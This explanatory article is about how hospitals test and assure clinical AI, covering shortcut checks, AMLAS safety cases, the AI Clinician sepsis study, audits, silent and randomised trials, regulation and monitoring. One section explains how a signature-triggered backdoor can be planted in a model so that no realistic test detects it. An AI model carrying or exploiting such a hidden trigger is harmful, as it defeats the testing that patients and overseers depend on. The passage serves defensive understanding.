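
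The drop measures more than pattern matching. To choose "None of the other answers", a model has to reject every alternative, and this may be harder than recognising the best one. People can find such questions harder too. The difference between models is more informative because they all faced the same change. Newer models have since replaced the six, so the figures illustrate the test better than they describe current systems.

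Another check is to withhold the image that a question asks about. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a set of stress tests from Microsoft, did this with picture-based questions from the New England Journal of Medicine. GPT-5 answered about 81% correctly with the images and about 68% without them. Guessing among five options would give 20%.

Much of that 68% may be legitimate, since the text describes the patient and a good doctor could sometimes diagnose the disease from it. The model may also have seen the questions during training or learned which diseases are common in such quizzes. Either way, the score with images is a poor measure of how well the model reads them. Testers can remove the image without knowing which clue the model uses instead, but they need to make other changes to find out.

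Both checks assess the test as much as the model. To learn how a system will treat its patients, a hospital needs to test the system on altered versions of the kind of messages and records that the system will receive in use.

### Behaviour planted so that no test can find it

A more thorough search will usually find more shortcuts, but it can't rule out every kind of hidden behaviour. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A backdoor is a secret change to a model that lets someone alter its answer by slightly changing the input. In the proof, a dishonest company training a model for a client can build in a check based on a digital signature, the mathematical technique computers use to verify who sent a message. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, which only someone with the secret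 key can produce.

A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. If the signature scheme is secure, no test that runs in a realistic time and examines only inputs and outputs can distinguish this model from one without the backdoor. For certain simple kinds of model, the researchers also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that inspecting all the model's numbers and its training data would not reveal the backdoor.

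Nobody designed an ordinary shortcut to escape detection, unlike the backdoor. The model learned the shortcut because it lowered the loss on real patients, so the feature behind it must be present in the training data. The shortcut can harm future patients only if that feature appears, disappears or changes its meaning among them. A tester may therefore find it by examining enough of the right cases. The backdoor would almost never affect a patient unless somebody deliberately used it, because a valid signature would practically never occur by chance in an X-ray.

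The theorem rules out a universal test that certifies any model, regardless of who made it. It does not show that correlations with chest drains or hospital markers are undetectable, so developers should still look for them. A hospital worried about tampering needs other protections, such as control over who trains the model and who can alter the images it receives.

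## From test results to a decision to deploy

A test gives a result for one version of a model on one set of patients. Before a hospital uses the system, someone has to decide whether the combined results are good enough, and for which use. Safety engineers set out this reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Habli and colleagues consider a safety case essential for clinical AI because writing one exposes a team's unstated assumptions.

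### A safety case in six stages

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for writing safety cases about learned models. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage produces documents and ends with a template for the part of the argument that those documents support. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to software that brakes a car for pedestrians, and counts 34 pieces of evidence in all. The method mainly covers models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before release.

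| Stage | What the team has to establish | For a system that detects collapsed lungs (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the model must do for the whole system to be safe in a stated setting | Flag collapsed lungs in emergency patients before treatment, with a radiologist reading every film |
| Requirements | The same aim in measurable terms | Find at least 80% of collapsed lungs, with false alarms on at most 3% of other films |
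| Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Films from untreated patients and from every machine in the department |
| Learning | Reasons for the choice of model and settings, and a passed internal test | A log of why the team chose this network and threshold |
| Verification | The model meets each requirement on data its developers never saw | A separate team collects difficult films |
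| Deployment | The requirements still hold once the model is part of the hospital's system | The hospital runs the model in its own department and plans a response to each expected error |

In the first stage, the team describes the clinical pathway, including how closely an independent clinician will check the output. It also states what risk is acceptable, for example by comparison with the existing service. If the team relies on a radiologist to catch mistakes, it has to allow for automation bias at this stage.

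The second stage turns clinical aims into numbers. Hawkins and colleagues warn of a "semantic gap" between what people intend and what they can write down, and they think even a credible set of requirements is very hard to formalise in an open setting. The data stage is similarly difficult. In their example, a road-sign system must handle 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction, or 16,856 combinations. No dataset will cover everything, so the team has to identify the gaps and explain why they don't make the system unsafe.

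Verifiers need to be sufficiently independent of the developers and to keep their test data secret. They look for realistic cases that make the model fail. If the developers saw those cases, they could correct the model for each one without correcting the general fault.

The finished argument is a tree. Its top claim, that the model meets its safety requirements in the stated setting, rests on narrower claims about requirements, data and tests, and each branch ends in a document. On the original collection of X-rays, the invented drain model finds 80% of collapsed lungs and raises false alarms on 1% of other films, which meets both requirements in the table. Its safety case still fails on the claim that the data are relevant, because the system is for untreated patients and most patients with collapsed lungs in the collection had already been treated. A reviewer could raise this objection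 without having thought of drains.

### Room for doubt in the argument

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS requirements always concern performance and robustness. A robust model still performs well on inputs that differ somewhat from its training data. A team can meet both kinds of requirement without showing that the model relies on the right evidence.

Under the method, if the team discovers behaviour that could contribute to a hazard and that the wider hazard analysis could not have identified, it must write a requirement to prevent that behaviour. In the deployment stage, the team lists the errors it expects, designs a response to each, and justifies the list as sufficient. This justification is a good place to acknowledge that the model may rely on correlations nobody has found.

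Admitting that some correlations may remain undiscovered is not enough to support a decision to deploy, so the team should also show how thoroughly it searched. It can plant shortcuts in copies of the model and report what share the searchers found. It can also have two groups search separately. Suppose one group finds eight correlations and the other finds six, with four on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's eight, which suggests that its six are about half of the total, so about 12 exist. Together the groups found ten, so about two remain. This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that all correlations are equally easy to find and leaves out any that neither group could recognise.

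Other evidence remains useful even if the search missed something. Examples are a measurement of how often the hospital's radiologists catch deliberately wrong predictions, and a rehearsed procedure for switching the model off.

A safety case can also go wrong because its writers already believe the conclusion. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which killed 14 people, found that those involved in the aircraft's safety case widely assumed it was safe anyway. A hospital should therefore ask somebody outside the project to argue that the system is unsafe.

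### Four hazards for the AI Clinician

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applies the principles of AMLAS to the AI Clinician, the system that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses for patients with sepsis. The paper uses expert opinion and published research to define four hazardous situations in which a patient gets too little or too much of either treatment. It then counts how often clinicians made these unsafe decisions in intensive-care records containing 984,269 decision points.

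| Patient's state | Unsafe decision | Decision points with a patient in this state | Share in which clinicians made the unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | Maximum dose of vasopressor | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low pressure in both the arteries and the large veins near the heart | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
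| Normal arterial pressure, high pressure in the large veins, and more than 10 litres of fluid retained | Maximum dose of fluid | 9,409 | 37% |

The original AI Clinician made the unsafe choice less often than the clinicians had in three of the four situations. In the rare third one, the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers then retrained the system with a changed goal:

total reward = reward for the patient's outcome at 90 days − 30 × number of unsafe decisions

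The outcome reward is positive if the patient survives and negative if the patient dies. The team chose a penalty of 30 by trial and error, to make it large enough to change the recommendations.

Clinicians had made 21,489 unsafe decisions. At the same decision points, the original system made 20,079 unsafe recommendations and the retrained one made 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians. But retraining reduced the system's unsafe recommendations by only 1,150, or about 6%, because a penalty makes a recommendation less likely without forbidding it. A simple filter could have withheld all 18,929 and left those decisions to a doctor.

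One reason not to force the system to choose the opposite treatment is that some of the "unsafe" decisions were probably right. Doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages. They may also have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well, since the unsafe decisions in the first situation were more common among less severely ill patients. Some patients near the end of life probably remained in the data, although the researchers had tried to exclude them.

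The study does not show that the retrained system would save lives. The researchers estimated the system's value from the old records. The estimate was slightly below the original system's, as one would expect once penalties count, and far above the clinicians'. They acknowledge that it is difficult to judge a treatment policy from records of other people's decisions, and they did not assess how patients fared after the decisions they had labelled safe or unsafe.

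The four limits concern harmful doses, so they apply whatever correlation leads the system to recommend one. But they cover only the listed harms, and Festor and colleagues name others, such as giving fluid rapidly to a patient with heart failure. They also depend on the electronic record. If the record understates how much fluid a patient has retained, the limit on fluid may not take effect when it should.

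Festor and colleagues describe their approach as necessary but not sufficient. They left out the data and deployment stages of AMLAS, so their work is only part of a safety case. Ibrahim Habli helped write both the AMLAS guidance and this study, so the study is not an independent test of the method.

### An audit that starts from errors

A hospital that buys a system may have no safety case to read. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure that developers and hospitals can carry out together. The auditors define the intended use, map the parts of the system and the clinical task that could contribute to an error, and collect the relevant documents. They list possible failures and their consequences, which engineers call failure modes and effects analysis. Then they test the model by studying its errors, comparing its performance across subgroups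 of patients and altering inputs. Finally, the developers and the hospital decide what to change and when to audit again.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited a model that detects hip fractures. On average it did at least as well as radiologists, but it made more errors on abnormal bones, such as those altered by Paget's disease. The balance between missed fractures and false alarms also shifted considerably at a new hospital. A hospital can act on such findings by not using the model for some patients and by resetting the threshold for flagging a fracture, even if nobody knows which features of the image caused the errors.

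Studying errors can reveal failures missing from the auditors' list. But an audit before deployment uses past films, and those in the live service may differ.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system runs on live patient data, but the patients' clinicians don't see its output. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, this tests things that external validation on stored data cannot, such as whether the system's inputs arrive reliably and whether it would send too many alerts.

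*The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 during development but 0.50 on live patients, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. Nobody had to suspect the image format in advance to discover the failure, and no infant's treatment depended on the faulty predictions.

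A silent trial would also quickly reveal the invented drain model's failure. Among 200 untreated emergency patients, about 20 would have a collapsed lung. The hospital would expect the model to find 16 of them, but it would probably find one or none.

Skipping this step can have serious consequences. Epic's sepsis model was in use at more than half of US hospitals, yet missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all inpatients, according to figures cited in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). A hospital could have measured both rates on its own patients before showing anyone an alert.

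Such a trial works only if someone finds out the right answers. If the hospital accepts the diagnosis on record, a collapsed lung that both the doctor and the model missed will count as a success for the model. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* suggests that this weakness is common. It found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the system's output against the patients' true condition on site. Those that did varied widely in how thorough they were. The review also found little discussion of how people would use the systems, and no formal guidelines for running such trials.

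In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) see a major gap in local evidence of how AI products perform. Their collaboration is now writing guidance for silent trials. In the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, Melissa McCradden says the group would like silent trials to become mandatory for hospitals adopting AI tools. The case for this is good wherever a hospital can run the trial at modest cost, though small hospitals may need help checking diagnoses.

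A silent trial cannot show what would happen if people acted on the system's output, because nobody does so during the trial. The asthma rule would pass one easily, because doctors would keep sending asthma patients with pneumonia to intensive care. A silent trial also does not measure over-reliance. *High Time for Pathology AI* adds that such a trial cannot directly establish whether a system saves pathologists any work or time.

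### What a randomised trial adds

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients' clinicians see the system's output. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a difference in results larger than chance would explain comes from using the system. That difference includes the effects of clinicians relying too much on the system, ignoring its alerts or changing treatment.

Such an effect is hard to establish without randomisation. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of a sepsis warning system in more than 590,000 patient encounters. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when nobody addressed it. This is encouraging, but staff chose which alerts to answer quickly, and the patients whose alerts went unanswered may have differed in ways that affected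 their survival.

A trial can also overturn a good test result. Reinke and colleagues mention systems for detecting bowel polyps that had improved detection in validation. In a randomised trial in community practice, a system of this kind did not help doctors find more clinically important growths, and it increased irrelevant findings and made the procedure longer.

Few products have been through such a trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues checked all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 and linked 34 to registered trials. Only three of those trials had a main outcome that directly concerned patients' health, such as death or serious illness, while 28 used diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. The researchers found registrations through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they will have missed some trials, but probably too few to affect this conclusion. *Randomised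 controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, by Han, Acosta and colleagues, reviewed 86 randomised trials of clinical AI. Seventy of them (81%) reported a positive result on their main outcome, but most of those outcomes concerned diagnostic performance.

Even a trial that counts deaths can miss a harmful correlation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 pneumonia patients get usual care and 1,000 get care guided by a score that has learned the asthma rule. Doctors send the asthma patients home and give the intensive-care beds this frees up to other patients, who benefit.

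| Deaths (invented figures) | Usual care | Care guided by the score |
|---|---|---|
| Among 100 asthma patients | 5 | 20 |
| Among 900 other patients | 90 | 72 |
| All 1,000 patients | 95 | 92 |

Overall, slightly fewer patients die with the score, but it quadruples deaths among those with asthma. The trial shows this only if someone compares patients with and without asthma. If nobody has recorded which patients belong to a group, the trial can't show harm to that group. A randomised trial therefore shows whether the system does more good than harm overall, which is the most important fact for a decision to deploy, but it doesn't replace the search for correlations.

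Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, object that conventional trials are too slow and poorly suited to AI tools, which keep changing. By the time a trial ends, the company may be selling another version. This is a fair objection to repeating a full trial for every update, but a weaker reason to run none, since a trial also shows how clinicians respond to this kind of advice, and much of that will carry over to the next version. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials and careful estimates from existing records before a randomised trial, which reserves the expensive trial for systems that have passed cheaper tests.

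### What the rules require in late 2026

Regulators don't generally demand a randomised trial before an AI device goes on sale. They do require manufacturers to manage risk, and most follow ISO 14971. The standard covers known and foreseeable hazards, whose risks the manufacturer must reduce first through inherently safe design, then through protective measures in the device or its manufacture, and last through information for users and training. For the drain model, this order favours retraining on films of untreated patients over adding a warning to the manual. After release, the manufacturer must look for hazards it had not recognised.

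A companion guide to machine learning, BS/AAMI 34971:2023, keeps the same process and adds questions specific to learned models. It covers data problems such as selection bias, confounding and proxy variables, as well as users who trust a system too much. A manufacturer who follows it would have to consider whether treatment or hospital practice explains a pattern in the records. But the guide is advisory, and the standard itself sets no minimum accuracy.

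In the United States, most AI devices reach the market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that gaps in evidence can pass from one product to the next, because the older device may have had little clinical testing. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* warns that clearance does not certify clinical benefit. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that companies describe their data, keep test data independent of development data, report results for relevant subgroups, address bias and plan for monitoring. FDA guidance does not bind companies, and this draft concentrates on device performance in the intended patients.

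Separate FDA guidance, finalised in December 2024, covers planned changes to a model. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended modifications, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. Each retrained model may have learned a new shortcut, so the plan's safety depends on the tests it prescribes.

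In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to control foreseeable hazards in the same order as ISO 14971 and to supply clinical evidence for the intended purpose. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs approval from an independent body, which also makes an AI device "high-risk" under the AI Act of 2024. The Act then adds duties:

- Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, before turning to other controls and to information for users.
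- Article 10 requires the provider to examine the data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, and to identify gaps. The provider must also state its assumptions about what the data measure, which would include the assumption that cost measures need.
- Article 14 requires a design that allows people to oversee the system, recognise automation bias and override or stop the system.
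- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the instructions must state the accuracy.

The Omnibus law of 2026 postponed these duties until 2 August 2028 for AI covered by product legislation, including medical devices, and until 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as those for triaging emergency patients. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate bill that would move medical devices to a part of the Act where these articles would not apply to them directly. The duties will apply to medical devices from the 2028 date unless that bill becomes law first.

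The United Kingdom has no counterpart to the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates clinical AI as a medical device, and since June 2025 manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor products after sale. The MHRA, the FDA and Canada's regulator have jointly published principles of good machine learning practice, which say that training and test data should be independent in their patients, sites and methods of acquisition. The MHRA has also tested difficult products with their makers in a programme called AI Airlock, and in 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules. In England, NHS standards go further by requiring both the manufacturer of health software and the organisation that deploys it to keep a hazard log and write a clinical safety case.

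| Rule | Search for harmful correlations | Performance figures |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Required so far as the hazard is foreseeable | No minimum |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Recommended, mainly through checks for bias and results by subgroup | Recommended for the intended patients |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Required so far as the hazard is foreseeable | Clinical evidence for the intended purpose |
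| AI Act, Articles 9 and 10 | Required for foreseeable risks and for biases in the data | Tests against measures chosen in advance |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Not required as such | Required, with accuracy stated in the instructions |
| NHS safety standards in England | Required as part of the hazard log and safety case | No minimum |

Manufacturers can now foresee that a model may rely on the hospital, the treatment or the scanner, so the rules that mention foreseeable hazards already oblige them to look for such reliance. The rules leave the method to the manufacturer, and none of them specifies how thoroughly to search for a kind of correlation that nobody has reported before.

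### Checking the process and checking the model

Many of these duties concern how a company works. An inspector can confirm that the team kept a hazard log, examined its data for bias and consulted clinicians. A team could do all this conscientiously and still train a model that relies on drains, so approving the process cannot replace testing the model that the hospital will use.

A high test score alone doesn't show whether the test patients resemble the patients the model is meant for, whether the developers had already seen the test data, or how many models they tried before reporting the best. Those facts are in the development records. A hospital should therefore ask for both the records and the test results, and make sure that the results belong to the exact version it is about to install.

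### After release

Approval rests on assumptions about the hospital that may stop being true. Hawkins and colleagues want hospitals and other users to monitor those assumptions throughout the system's use, with a planned response if one fails. For example, if the emergency department began to X-ray patients only after inserting a drain, the system's test results would no longer apply to the department's patients. Monitoring also covers more patients than any trial, so it can reveal a failure that affects one person in several thousand.

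Habli and colleagues argue that a safety case written only once cannot account for such changes, partly because an AI system alters the clinical setting the case describes. They recommend updating the case with data from actual use.

Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 AI devices, of which 6% were associated with recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. These figures include only problems that led to a recall, and a hidden shortcut may never lead to one.

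Monitoring cannot replace the earlier checks. Suppose a hospital sees 20 untreated patients with a collapsed lung each month, installs the drain model without a silent trial and reviews its results monthly. By the first review, the model will have missed the collapsed lung in 19 or 20 of them, and those patients' safety will have depended entirely on the radiologists. A silent trial would have given the hospital the same information without letting the model influence anyone's care.

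Deploying a system also distorts the data used to monitor it. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 20% of a group of patients will deteriorate if their care does not change. Nurses see the warning and treat them earlier, and only 10% deteriorate. The model now appears to overestimate the risk by a factor of two, although it did what the hospital wanted. If the developers retrain it on these records, the new version will learn that such patients are at lower risk and may stop warning the nurses about them. This is the same error as the asthma rule, except that the model's own warnings made the records misleading.

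A hospital can reduce this problem by recording which predictions clinicians saw and what they did in response. It could also withhold the output for a small random share of patients to keep an undistorted measurement, but that is hard to justify once a trial has shown that the system saves lives.
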